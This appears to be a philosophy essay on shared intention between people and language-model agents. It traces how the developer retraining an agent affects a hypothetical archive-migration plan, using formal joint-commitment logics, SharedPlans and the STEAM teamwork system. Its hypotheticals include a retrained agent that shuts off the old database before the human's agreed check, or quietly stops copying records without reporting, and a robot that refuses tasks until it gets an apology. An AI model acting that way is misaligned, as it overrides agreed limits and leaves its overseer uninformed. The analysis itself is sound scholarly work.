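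Keshet explains the first requirement by comparing a person's thought with a thermometer's reading. Someone who thinks she sees a dog in a yard has a thought about a dog that means something to her, and she is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. He calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the reading's derived, and he holds that language models, like thermometers, have only the derived kind. A person can also take her actions as her own. If she intends to keep a promise and fails, she can later see that she has failed, and can admit the failure or disown the promise. Keshet finds no point of view in a model from which it could admit a failure or disown a promise.

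His conclusion alone would not trouble Ana much, because the five-year-old is baking the cake with her grandfather even though she is not morally responsible for it in the way an adult would be. His premises would trouble Ana more, because if the agent's apparent intention is about the archive only in the way a thermometer's reading is about a room, Ana's intention has nothing to interlock with, and the agent cannot express readiness for a joint commitment.

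Part of the case that models lack these things concerns sampling, the partly random picking of each next fragment of text. Keshet says that the variation this produces is not choice. He is right, but people who think models do have these things can agree with him. If engineers removed the randomness, the agent would respond to the same input in the same way every time, and it would be no clearer whether it was committed to keeping the old database on.

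The rest of the case relies more on training. Keshet argues that a model learns to predict the next fragment of human text, which rewards it for matching statistical regularities and not for understanding or truth. He infers that its competence comes from recognising patterns without any grasp of meaning. This does not follow, because a process can produce abilities it does not directly reward, as evolution did when selection for reproduction produced humans who can do algebra. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, but developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning as well, in which the model generates attempts and the training strengthens the successful ones. None of this proves that the agent understands anything, but it means that someone would have to look for intention-like states in the model, because we cannot tell from the training objective whether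 they are there.

Keshet also uses the symbol grounding problem, the worry that symbols defined only by other symbols cannot acquire a meaning of their own. He extends it to models that process images and sound, arguing that they often neglect this input in favour of text. The argument is harder to apply to an archive, because it consists of digital records. The agent can open a record, copy it, and learn from an error message that it was wrong about the format. It has no such contact with the patients, so it may understand "record" better than "allergy".

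Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, will resist the whole approach. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough to make a system's states meaningful for it, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. He adds that even a complex functional organisation is insufficient without intrinsic significance, which is the claim functionalists dispute. His answer will satisfy someone who already agrees with Searle that manipulating symbols is not understanding, but it gives others little new reason to change their minds.

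Keshet is more persuasive about promises. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one context and a justification for breaking them in another. He says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. That seems too strong, since a model with both texts in its context can at least try. But if nobody puts them in the same context, the conflict never comes up. To own a commitment, an agent must later recognise the commitment as its own, and whether Ana's agent can do that depends partly on what we count as the agent.

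### Asking for less

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, think that the usual requirements would exclude too many partners. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can intend to pour a cup of coffee without many beliefs, such as that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. He concluded that a creature has either a whole web of attitudes or none. Strasser and Wilby answer that infants and some animals seem to join in activities with others, and that children must acquire the web gradually. Searle holds that mental states are biological phenomena like digestion, but Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be only one way of producing an agent.

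Strasser and Wilby propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the human and the machine meet different conditions. The machine contributes to a shared goal and can be highly skilled at choosing means, but it cannot compare, evaluate or reconsider ends. They would treat it as fully rational about means but not at all rational about ends. They also think it could bear some moral responsibility within a limited domain.

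Bratman requires both partners to intend the end, so two people making hollandaise sauce are not really collaborating if one of them is doing it at gunpoint. A machine without ends of its own is not being forced, but it doesn't clearly intend the sauce either. Comparing the machine with an infant helps little, because a toddler who helps her father build a tower wants the tower, even though she may understand almost nothing about his mind. Her case suggests that shared action takes less thought than Davidson supposed, but it leaves open whether a partner without a goal of its own can take part.

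The archive also shows how hard it is to separate means from ends. Suppose it contains records for a Meier and a Meyer with the same date of birth. Estimating how likely they are to be the same person is a question of means. Whether a tidier archive is worth the risk of combining two people's allergies is partly a question of ends, because it depends on what the archive is for, and a minimal partner would have to leave that decision to Ana. Strasser and Wilby thought machines would need artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a person, before they could reason about ends. Today's language models will readily argue that safety matters more than tidiness, though Keshet would call this a simulation of reasoning.

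Schmidt and Loidolt sort human-machine interactions into four kinds, partly by whether the two share a goal and whether humans have anticipated everything the machine may do. In *coordination* they share no goal. A virus scanner might pause when its user needs the computer's memory, and request some back when it finds something suspicious. In *collaboration* they share a goal that the human sets, and the machine stays within a range of behaviour that humans have fully planned. In *cooperation* the human still sets the goal, but the machine may find its own way to reach it. Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet that keeps taking a winding path through the shade. The scientists let it carry on, and months later they discover energy fields that would have drained it had it travelled in the sun. The fourth kind, *social partnership*, requires that each partner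 be conscious and that it be possible to treat each as an end in itself and not merely as a means.

By this classification, Ana and the agent cooperate, because nobody worked out in advance what the agent would do with every record. Cooperation involves a shared goal and the agent's ability to take account of what Ana is doing towards it. It doesn't involve intentional action by the machine, a sense of "we", or trust, which Schmidt and Loidolt would replace with measured reliability. They are less clear about joint commitment, writing in one place that human-machine collaboration doesn't involve it and in another that such collaboration requires it. The second passage may refer to a weaker kind of commitment that a program can represent as information, since they generally hold that a commitment without consciousness only mimics a human one and lacks its "inner affirmation".

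Schmidt and Loidolt survey five accounts of joint action and find that robotics researchers nearly always use Bratman's, because a program can represent goals and plans. They think this leaves out much of what matters when people act together. They may be right about friendship, but it is less obvious that keeping to a plan requires inner affirmation. A company can be committed to paying its suppliers without feeling anything. Someone who thinks commitment requires consciousness could reply that the company's commitment depends on that of its directors, who do have feelings.

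In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow imagines a series of creatures that have beliefs and desires but no long-term intentions. He does not discuss AI, but long-term intentions seem to be the part of Bratman's theory that is hardest for a machine to supply. The simplest creature has no desires about what others do, like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. The next also wants others to act in certain ways, and so may help them. The third has desires about others' desires as well. When two creatures of this third kind walk down Fifth Avenue, each wants them both to walk, and to do so because they both want to. Each wants neither of them to continue unless the other does, and neither wants to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants. All of this is common knowledge between them.

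Asarnow thinks these two creatures walk together as truly as two friends who meet by chance at 65th Street and chat as they walk to 59th. One might object that their desires could change at any moment, and that either could wander off without being irrational. He replies that people with intentions are sometimes irrational too. He also adds a fourth creature, which can decide what to do now. Its decisions last a short while, and the creature would be irrational to reverse one while its beliefs and desires stayed the same.

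Asarnow therefore keeps a substitute for each of Bratman's conditions and drops the long-term plan. He accepts that his creatures then cannot plan a party together, even in principle. Ana needs a plan that lasts six weeks. If the agent lost its notes every night, it might resemble the fourth creature. Each morning it would be willing to copy a batch with her, but nothing they settled on Monday would rule anything out for Friday. The notes allow the agent to keep to a plan from one day to the next, provided it acts on them.

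### Whether a robot can hold you to something

If the agent turned the old database off early, Ana would want to say "but we agreed". Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that people could have such claims on robots, and robots on people, even if the robots feel nothing. His examples are closer to Marta and José's walk than to the right to vote or the right not to be sold. In one, Arnold gets tired on a hike with Anita and walks off without a word, so he owes her in particular an explanation. Philosophers call a claim like Anita's, which is held against a particular person, a directed claim.

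Löhr then imagines that Anita has no consciousness but behaves exactly as before, and then that she is a robot. Her complaints and Arnold's apologies still serve their purpose of letting each know what the other requires to keep cooperating. Löhr assumes, without trying to prove it, that this purpose determines when words like "entitled" are correct. If so, we can correctly say that the robot is entitled to an explanation.

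The robot has to be able to judge whether a criticism is justified and, most importantly, to refuse. Löhr describes a household robot that John keeps pushing. It refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises, and if he pushes it again, he will need to do much more than apologise. Löhr also denies that such claims belong to the robot's owner or maker. If the robot puts too much salt in the soup, it can give Arnold a reason or an excuse, whereas the company could only refer him to an engineer, who would explain the learning algorithm. Löhr compares this to asking a neuroscientist why a boy spilled the milk.

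The argument is weakest where it moves from a useful way of talking to a real entitlement. Keshet makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Keshet says this strategy may work well without giving the system either. Schmidt and Loidolt would say that the robot's complaint has only the outward form of a complaint. Löhr's hiking story raises the same doubt. When he explains why Arnold should not abandon the robot, he mentions their future cooperation and the risk of losing an expensive machine, which are reasons that concern Arnold and the owner. Arnold would wrong a human Anita by abandoning her, but he can have these reasons to look after the robot even if he could not wrong it. The soup example does not settle the matter either, because a waiter may explain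 why the soup is salty, but the restaurant refunds the money.

This objection is weaker against the claims that people have on machines. If the agent treats an automatic test as the last check, the mistake can harm Ana, and her complaint may lead the agent to turn the old database back on and correct its notes. Perhaps the agent could have duties to her in Löhr's thin sense without having any rights against her. This would reverse our relation to infants, who have claims on us but owe us nothing.

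Retraining makes an agent's status as a party less secure, even in this thin sense. A complaint can only have an effect if whatever receives it also guides what happens next. And if the developer trained the agent never to refuse, it would no longer meet Löhr's main condition, so on his account it would also lose its entitlements. They don't protect the agent much if the developer can remove them this way.

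### Which thing made the agreement?

It is hard to say what entity made the offer that Ana accepted on the first day. Perrier and Bennett conclude that language-model agents lack the firm identity, continuity and persistence we expect of ordinary agents, because the model is stateless and sensitive to chance and wording. We need to distinguish Ana's agent from its character and from its memory of what it said yesterday, because retraining affects some of these and not others. We usually don't need to make these distinctions with a person.

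The weights are one candidate. If we mean those exact numbers, they do not survive retraining. If we mean the model as something with a history, it does survive, as a football team survives a change of players. In either case, the weights do not seem able to owe Ana anything. The same weights may be serving thousands of other people, and what she agreed with her agent is recorded only in the agent's context.

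The running instance, meaning one session of the software working through one context, has a better claim to have made the offer. While the session lasts, it can also answer for the offer, since Ana can ask it what it meant. But the session ended on the first evening, long before the retraining, so it cannot owe her anything in week six. And if the software runs several sessions side by side to copy batches faster, only one of them made the offer. The others would then be free to turn the old database off, which would surprise Ana.

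She would probably say that she made the agreement with the assistant, the courteous character that writes to her under a product name. That character may well survive retraining, which is why the first message the next morning looks the same. But it survives as Hamlet survives a change of actor, and a promise one actor makes on stage does not leave Hamlet with an obligation the next night. The same character also makes different arrangements with each of the many other people it talks to.

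The most promising candidate for a party to the plan is the agent together with its memory files, which includes the model, the software, the notes and the permission to open the archive. This combination contains both the record of the agreement and whatever acts on it. Retraining changes the model that reads the files but not the files themselves. This is somewhat like a pharmacist leaving a hospital pharmacy, where her successor can find a commitment in the files and honour it on the pharmacy's behalf.

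Perrier and Bennett would object that memory is just more context, and they are right that a file is not enough. If the retrained model ignores the line about the old database, Ana no longer has a partner in that part of the plan, however complete the notes are. But if the agent still acts on the line and answers for it when she complains, there is little reason to say she has lost her partner. Whether this candidate survives therefore depends on what the retraining changed, and it could survive for some parts of the plan and not for others. The same test applies if the developer replaces the model with another version.

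Copying creates another difficulty. If an engineer duplicated the notes and the software on a second server, both systems would have a record of making the same offer. When a company splits, lawyers write down who takes on which debts, and someone could do the same for agents. Without such a decision, there may be no answer to which system owes Ana anything.

There are also limits to what even this candidate could owe Ana. It can give her an explanation, warn her or correct a mistake, but it cannot compensate the hospital for lost records, because it owns nothing. Strasser and Wilby raise the possibility of liability insurance for artificial systems, but somebody else would have to pay the premiums, and Ana might do better to take a serious complaint to whoever pays them.

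That could be the developer, which carries out the retraining and still exists afterwards. It is a company, so it can make contracts and pay damages. But it is not a party to the plan, because it never joined Ana's commitment to move the archive and has no intention about the archive that could interlock with hers. It is also not the only possible addressee, since Keshet also lists the hospital that deployed the agent and Ana, as its user, among those responsible. In Löhr's example, the robot's company denies responsibility for the salty soup, but he says that the owner remains responsible if the robot breaks other people's property. A wrongly merged patient record seems closer to the second case.

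If the developer separately promised to keep the present version running until her last check, Ana could hold it to that. A promise to retrain the model only in ways that left her plan intact would be much harder to keep, because the developer does not know what the plan contains and could not tell which changes to avoid without asking her.

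## Formal models of joint commitment and plan revision

A programmer who wants machines to work as a team must decide exactly when one of them may give up a goal and whom it must tell first. Starting in about 1990, several computer scientists addressed this problem by defining joint commitment in formal logic. Their definitions are precise enough to check, clause by clause, what happens to Ana's arrangement when the developer retrains the agent.

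### Two cars in a convoy

Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate through signs and rules. To explain the difference, *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of driver A leading driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does likewise. They also mutually believe this, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

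This resembles Bratman's persistence interdependence, but it isn't enough to keep a convoy together. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives after all, he has to give up leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away while B wonders what is going on. Or B may recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop, even though A would have waited for him. As long as each driver thinks the other might have made a private discovery, both can misread innocent behaviour. In a real convoy, B signals when he knows the way, and until he signals, A assumes he is still following.

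### From one agent's goal to a joint one

Levesque and colleagues start with a single agent's *persistent goal*. In the formulas below, x and y are agents, p is what they want to bring about, and q is a background condition that gives them reason to want it. BEL and GOAL stand for believing and wanting. ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", ◇ means "at some point", and □ means "from now on". UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true.

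```
PGOAL(x, p, q) =
    BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧
    UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),
           GOAL(x, ◇p) )
```

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. If a better option appears, x keeps the goal unless the option leads it to believe that q no longer holds. This agent can drop its goal only for reasons fixed from the start, whereas Bratman's planner can reconsider for any good enough reason.

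The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to treat the pair as a single agent. Belief becomes mutual belief (MB), and the goal becomes a *mutual goal* (MG), meaning that x and y mutually believe that they both want p.

```
MG(x, y, p) = MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p))

First attempt at JPG(x, y, p, q) =
    MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧
    UNTIL( MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q),
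           MG(x, y, p) )
```

In this version of a *joint persistent goal* (JPG), the partners mutually believe that p is not yet true and have p as a mutual goal. They keep this goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

This version fails for a reason that the paper credits to Henry Kautz. Suppose A alone discovers that he cannot lead B home. A rational agent does not pursue what it believes impossible, so A has to drop the goal, and the two no longer have a mutual goal. But the mutual goal was supposed to last until there was a *mutual* belief, and B has not heard anything yet. The UNTIL clause is therefore false. Because that clause about the future had to be true at the outset for the drivers to be jointly committed, the paper concludes that "there cannot have been a JPG to start with".

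It would not help to let partners drop the goal as soon as their mutual belief wavers, since any uncertainty about the other car would then dissolve the convoy. Instead, Levesque and colleagues weaken what each partner has to keep. They call the result a *weak goal* (WG):

```
WG(x, y, p) =
    [ ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ]
  ∨ [ BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)) ]
  ∨ [ BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)) ]
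```

A partner with a weak goal is either still trying to achieve p, or believes that p is achieved and wants both partners to believe it, or believes that p is impossible and wants both to believe that. The final definition uses this in its last clause, where WMG is the *weak mutual goal*:

```
WMG(x, y, p) = MB(x, y, WG(x, y, p) ∧ WG(y, x, p))

JPG(x, y, p, q) =
    MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧
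    UNTIL( MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q),
           WMG(x, y, p) )
```

The partners still have to start with a full mutual goal, but afterwards they only have to keep the weak one. This is enough to explain why A must tell B when he finds that he doesn't know the way. The two do not yet mutually believe that the trip is impossible, so A must still have a weak goal. Since he is no longer trying to lead B home and does not believe that he has done so, the only way left to have a weak goal is to want B to learn that the trip is off.

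The proof assumes that an agent who finds p impossible never changes its mind, and that the partners can always reach the right mutual belief, though in practice no single message guarantees this. The paper suggests that the result explains why contracts usually require something the other side can inspect, and why a contract that only required someone to think about a subject would be strange.

A partner must not quit just because he suspects that the other has quit. He has to continue until the two agree on the situation. He could waste a lot of work this way, but he can count on the other to tell him if the goal becomes hopeless. If Ana and the agent had a joint persistent goal, she could go on sampling batches without asking every morning whether the agent was still working towards the same goal.

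### What retraining does to the definition

Levesque and colleagues do not discuss agents that a third party can alter, so what follows extends their argument to that case. Let p be the proposition that the archive is in the new database and the old database stayed on until Ana's last check. Suppose that on the first day both partners have p as a goal, and that this is common knowledge between them. In the third week, the developer retrains the agent, after which it no longer has p as a goal.

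The agent does not believe that the archive has moved or that moving it is impossible, so under the definition it has no reason to inform Ana of either. It is also no longer trying to achieve p. None of the ways of having a weak goal applies, so its weak goal has lapsed.

Strictly speaking, the definition requires the partners to mutually believe that they have weak goals, and beliefs can be false. But agents in the model have perfect introspection, so an agent without a weak goal believes that it has none, which ends the mutual belief. It ends before Ana and the agent mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so the UNTIL clause is false. As in the first attempt, it follows that Ana and the agent never had a joint persistent goal, even on the first day.

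A's discovery about the route gave it a new belief, and a belief can create a duty to share it. Losing a goal creates no such duty, so even an agent still disposed to report every success and failure would have nothing to report. Retraining can also remove that disposition. If the retrained agent later found that the new database could not hold some of the old scans, it might stop copying them without telling anyone.

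The definition works better if retraining changes what the agent believes. Suppose the agent now believes that an automatic test is the last check. When the test passes, the agent will believe that p has been achieved, and if it is still disposed to inform Ana, it will tell her that the job is done. She can then object, preferably before the agent turns anything off.

One might object that the argument has odd consequences. It implies that if A has a stroke halfway home and forgets about B, the two never had a joint persistent goal either. It also implies that even if two agents are exactly alike on the first day, only one of them may be jointly committed with its user that day, because a developer retrains the other three weeks later.

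One can relax the definition by considering only futures in which nobody interferes, much as Bratman does with "other things equal". Ana and the agent could then have had a joint persistent goal at the start. But the promise that partners will keep each other informed would also hold only if nobody interfered, so it would not cover retraining.

The assumption of perfect introspection is also doubtful for a language-model agent. After the retraining, the agent might read its notes and report that it will keep the old database on, although its new weights dispose it to do otherwise. If we count the report as its belief, Ana and the agent could still mutually believe that the agent has a goal it no longer has. This would still satisfy the formula for a joint persistent goal, but the theorem that each partner is then individually committed to p would no longer follow, because it depends on agents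 being right about their own goals.

Ana's own doubts can also prevent a joint persistent goal. Levesque and colleagues point out that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, or even believes that the other is suspicious of hers, the required mutual belief is missing. Their example is international treaties, which usually rely on verification for this reason. If Ana hears that the developer retrains its models every month and starts to doubt the agent's goals, she and the agent have no joint persistent goal, even if the developer never changes the version she works with.

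### Writing retraining into the escape condition

Perhaps the partners could provide for retraining in advance by using the condition q, which is meant for such cases. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest using it for an expiry date or an unresolvable disagreement. If q is "nobody has retrained the agent", retraining makes q false, and the partners are released once they mutually believe that it is false.

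The 1990 definition of a weak goal has a gap here. It does not cover a partner who privately learns that q is false. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996), review a version of the theory that closes the gap with a fourth possibility:

```
[ BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q)) ]
```

A partner who believes q no longer holds can now drop p and still have a weak goal, as long as it wants both partners to know that q no longer holds.

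Suppose the developer changes the weights on Thursday night. That makes q false, but the partners are released only when they mutually believe it is false. Reaching that mutual belief depends on the agent believing that it has been retrained and wanting Ana to know. The agent may not believe it has been retrained, because its notes are the same as the day before. Even if it does, its desire to tell Ana depends on the weights, so the retraining may have removed it. The repair therefore relies on the retrained agent to give a warning that is needed because that agent may be unreliable.

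The notice could instead come before the change, but this requires a different q, because on Wednesday it is still true that nobody has retrained the agent. Let q be "no retraining is due before the work is finished". If the developer announces on Monday that it will retrain the model on Thursday, q is false from Monday on, while the old weights are still running. The old agent can tell Ana, or she can tell it, and both still have their weak goals when they reach the mutual belief. They would also have three days to decide about the duplicate patients. An expiry date works the same way, as long as both partners know the date and it falls before the change.

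The notice could also come from the software that runs the model, which is separate from the weights. At the moment of the switch, the software might halt the copying, write to Ana, and put a notice in the agent's context before the new model does anything. If the party to the plan is the agent together with its software and files, this routine is part of that party and remains after the weights change. There must be no period when the retrained agent is working and nobody knows about the switch. The retrained model also has to process the notice and accept it, or only Ana will hold the belief.

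Either solution only ends the commitment in an orderly way. To continue, Ana and the agent have to make a new one, and Smith and Cohen describe how. One party commits by making a request, the other commits by confirming it, and together these acts create a joint persistent goal. A refusal frees the party who asked. The proof assumes that both speak sincerely. Ana could therefore restate the plan after each update and ask the agent to confirm it. But if the developer retrains the model every week, she will have a series of one-week commitments to a six-week job, which gives her little reason to leave the duplicate patients until the fifth week.

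### Plans that partners complete together

A joint persistent goal commits the partners to an outcome without settling who does what. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops a theory of SharedPlans that covers how partners divide the work, including parts they haven't worked out yet. In its main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate has decided on mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe. Dan doesn't need to know how she makes them, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time.

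To have a SharedPlan, the partners need a mutual belief about how to do the whole task and plans for the parts they have already assigned, though both may be incomplete. Each must also intend that the group do the task and that the other succeed with their part. If the partners know only part of the method, they must have agreed on a procedure for finding the rest. By this standard, Ana and the agent can leave the duplicate patients for later only if they have some idea of how they will decide what to do about them.

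Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. For example, Kate intends to make the appetizer, and Dan intends that she be able to. His intention doesn't oblige him to work out how to make it, but he may not plan anything he believes would get in her way. It also leads him to consider helping her, or warning her if he is about to need the same pan.

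A SharedPlan can become less complete as well as more complete. If Kate burns the mushrooms and gives up on the appetizer, she and Dan still have a plan for dinner, but it has a gap. She still intends that they make dinner, so she will consider telling Dan if she believes this will help fill the gap. If she opts out of the dinner altogether, whether she tells him depends on her other intentions, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus observe that some people explain themselves in such cases and some don't, and that engineers could build agents of either kind. They consider this flexibility an advantage over the model of Levesque and colleagues, in which a partner who gives up must always tell the other.

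The theory also gives a more natural account of Ana's first day. A SharedPlan describes what the partners believe and intend at a given time, so a later retraining does not mean they never had one. If the retraining removes only the agent's intention to sort the duplicate patients, the plan goes back to a less complete state. The agent still intends that they move the archive, so it has a reason to tell Ana about the gap if it notices it. If the retraining also removes the intention that they move the archive, the SharedPlan is over, and nothing in the theory requires the agent to tell her. This flexibility seems reasonable for dinner guests, but it would leave Ana worse off than the stricter rule, although the stricter rule would not have produced a warning either.

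### Changing the plan only by group decision

Partners who complete a plan as they go have to make the same changes to it. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, imagine two people who both intend "that we make dinner tonight". One updates this intention to dinner at Martha's house and the other to dinner at Larry's. Each decision is sensible on its own, but the two people will not have dinner together.

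To prevent this, Grosz and Hunsberger propose the coordinated cultivation requirement, under which partners revise their intentions about the joint activity only in accordance with the group's decisions. No single partner may change them alone, and in a larger team, some members may not change them without the others. While Bratman builds the ties between partners into what each of them intends, Grosz and Hunsberger keep the intentions simple and restrict how they may change, which makes their theory especially relevant to retraining.

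Once the group has given a task to one partner, the rule lets that partner decide how to do it. The agent can choose its batch sizes without asking Ana, but it cannot decide alone when the old database is shut off. The group can also delegate decisions to one member, which would explain why Ana is allowed to put the cardiology files first.

On this account, a group decision has a social side and a mental side. The partners establish it by an accepted procedure, which can be as informal as a nod and a wink. The decision then obliges each partner to adopt or revise the corresponding intentions. For machines, the procedure has to specify what each partner may contribute and when, which combinations of contributions count as a decision, and how every partner learns the result.

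Suppose the agent intended that the old database stay on until Ana's last check, but after the retraining it intends that the database stay on until an automatic test passes. Ana's intention has not changed, so the partners' intentions no longer match. The partners made no joint decision that explains the change, and neither decided on it alone. The agent did not compare the two arrangements and prefer the new one, and the developer may never have thought about databases.

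It makes more sense to read the rule as covering any change in the partners' intentions, whoever causes it. Its purpose is to keep the partners' intentions the same, and a change from outside defeats that purpose just as a private change of mind would. On this reading, the developer's update breaks the rule, even though neither Ana nor the agent has done anything wrong. If the rule covered only the partners' own revisions, as its wording suggests, it would be intact, because the agent did not revise anything.

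If the developer joined the group, it would need agreement to any retraining that affected the plan, both from Ana and from everyone else with a plan under way. A single hospital could then hold up an update for all of them. It seems more realistic for Ana to accept in advance that the developer may retrain the model, perhaps by agreeing to the developer's terms of service. Grosz and Hunsberger discuss delegating decisions within a group, but one could extend the idea to an outsider.

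This would permit the retraining, but it would not make every effect of the retraining a group decision. When Tom lets Jane choose where they go, she picks a place and he learns which one. In the archive case, nobody chose the automatic test or told Ana about it. The procedure for group decisions has to make each result known to all the members, so even a developer with full permission to retrain would not satisfy it if the retraining changed the plan without their knowledge. Ana and the retrained agent could realign their intentions by going through the plan again and agreeing on each point, but they would have to suspect a difference first or make a habit of doing this after every update.

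### Helicopter pilots that keep each other informed

Engineers have built working systems on these theories. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes simulated helicopter pilots that took part in military training exercises. At first, their programmers wrote separate coordination plans for each situation they could foresee, and the pilots failed in unforeseen ones. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another case, every helicopter ran out of ammunition and the company failed to infer that its mission was over.

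Tambe replaced these special plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork. STEAM takes its idea of commitment from the joint persistent goal and its layered, partly finished plans from SharedPlans. Before a team activity starts, the leader announces it and the others confirm. If the leader hears nothing within a time limit, it repeats the message. A pilot that privately learns that the activity is complete, impossible or irrelevant can end it only by updating the team's mutual beliefs. The rules also record how the activity depends on each role. If the team has no scout, another subteam with the right abilities can take over, and if none can, the company returns to base together.

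STEAM ran in an attack mission with up to eight helicopters, a transport mission with up to sixteen, and simulated football with teams of eleven. The transport mission reused all the teamwork rules from the attack mission, while the football team reused 38 per cent, partly because its players could not recognise when a teammate's pass had failed. In test runs of the attack mission, the new pilots avoided almost all the earlier pilots' failures. The helicopter teams took part in about ten exercises, and expert human pilots judged them favourably. The evidence comes from the system's own designer and from simulations, but the comparison with the earlier pilots is a fairly direct test of what the theory adds.

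Telling everyone everything takes many messages, so in STEAM a pilot sends one only if τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>, where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, C<sub>mt</sub> is the cost of the team acting on different beliefs, and C<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message. Tambe compared these "balanced" teams with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that rarely did. The cautious teams completed the attack mission but sent ten to twenty times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In the transport mission, a reckless team managed with one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

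Tambe developed a further refinement with enemy tanks in mind, but it also suits retraining well. Sometimes a pilot cannot be sure that what it has seen threatens the mission. If δ is the probability that it does, and C<sub>n</sub> is the nuisance of calling off the activity unnecessarily, the pilot should call it off only if δ × τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × C<sub>n</sub>. Otherwise it can send just a warning, which doesn't cause that nuisance.

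Tambe's pilots used only rough values such as "low" and "high", but suppose we measure Ana's case in hours of her work. Each update has a 5 per cent chance of upsetting the plan and a 90 per cent chance that she won't notice it. A mismatch would waste 100 hours, a message takes six minutes to read, and replanning unnecessarily wastes 8 hours. The left side, the expected loss from a mismatch, is 4.5 hours. The right side, the expected time spent reading the message and replanning unnecessarily, is 7.7 hours, so she should not start afresh after every update. But a warning takes only six minutes to read, so it would be worth sending even if it were much less useful than a definite notice. On these figures, Ana should hear about every update, though most won't matter.

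STEAM's pilots had two advantages over Ana. They all followed teamwork rules that their programmer could read and that nobody changed during a mission. They could also see some of the worst failures, such as a helicopter crash that made scouting impossible, whereas a retrained agent may keep copying records as smoothly as before.

Engineers could still borrow from STEAM by putting the most important commitments into the software around the model. For example, the software could block the command to turn off the old database until Ana has confirmed her last check, and this rule would keep working even if the developer changed the model's weights. It would not help with the duplicate patients, because nobody can write a rule for a decision the partners have not made yet.

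### A robot that asks for help

In *Robots that Work in Collaboration with People* (2004), Hoffman and Breazeal used the theory of joint intentions to design how Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, would share a simple task with a person. The task was to switch three coloured buttons on and off. Leonardo could understand some speech but could not talk, so it kept its partner informed through gestures.

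When Leonardo could do the next step, it pointed to itself and waited for its partner to agree. If its partner pressed a button instead, Leonardo glanced at the button, looked back at her and nodded to show that it counted the step as done. Sometimes a button did not light up, and Leonardo tried again. In the published sample session, the person moved a button out of reach and asked Leonardo to press it. Leonardo looked at the button, looked at her and held out its arms for help. It thus let her know that it had found it couldn't do its part, as a partner with a weak goal should.

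Hoffman and Breazeal report that the robot fitted its actions to its partner's and that its gestures kept her informed. This was a demonstration, with no measurements or comparison with a robot that did not nod. The task was also very easy to follow, because both partners were looking at the same three buttons. If an engineer had deleted the nodding routine overnight, the person would probably have noticed at the first button, whereas Ana may not notice a change in her agent for weeks.

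## Mutual belief about a partner that cannot be inspected

Leonardo's partner could see the three buttons and could see that Leonardo was looking at them too. When Leonardo nodded, she knew it had noticed what she did. Most theories of shared intention include a similar condition. Bratman wants each partner's intentions to be accessible to the other, Gilbert requires common knowledge that both have expressed their readiness, and Levesque and colleagues build mutual belief into every clause of their joint goal. Ana and the agent can both read their conversation, but Ana cannot see whether the agent is disposed to act on it.

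### Knowing that the other knows

Partners need some idea of each other's intentions, but they also need to know what their partner knows about them. Suppose Ana knows that the agent is disposed to keep the old database on, but isn't sure it knows that she has no other backup. If it thought she had one, it might switch the database off to deal with an urgent fault. So she spends a day making a backup, which the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

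*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses an old puzzle to show that this second layer can matter even when everyone knows the fact. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. If he says nothing else, neither ever can. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both answer "no" the first time and "yes" the second.

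Both children already knew what the father announced. But Alice didn't know whether she was muddy, and if she was clean, Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, a Bob who saw no mud would have answered "yes" at once. When he answered "no", Alice could infer that he saw mud, and that it had to be hers. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

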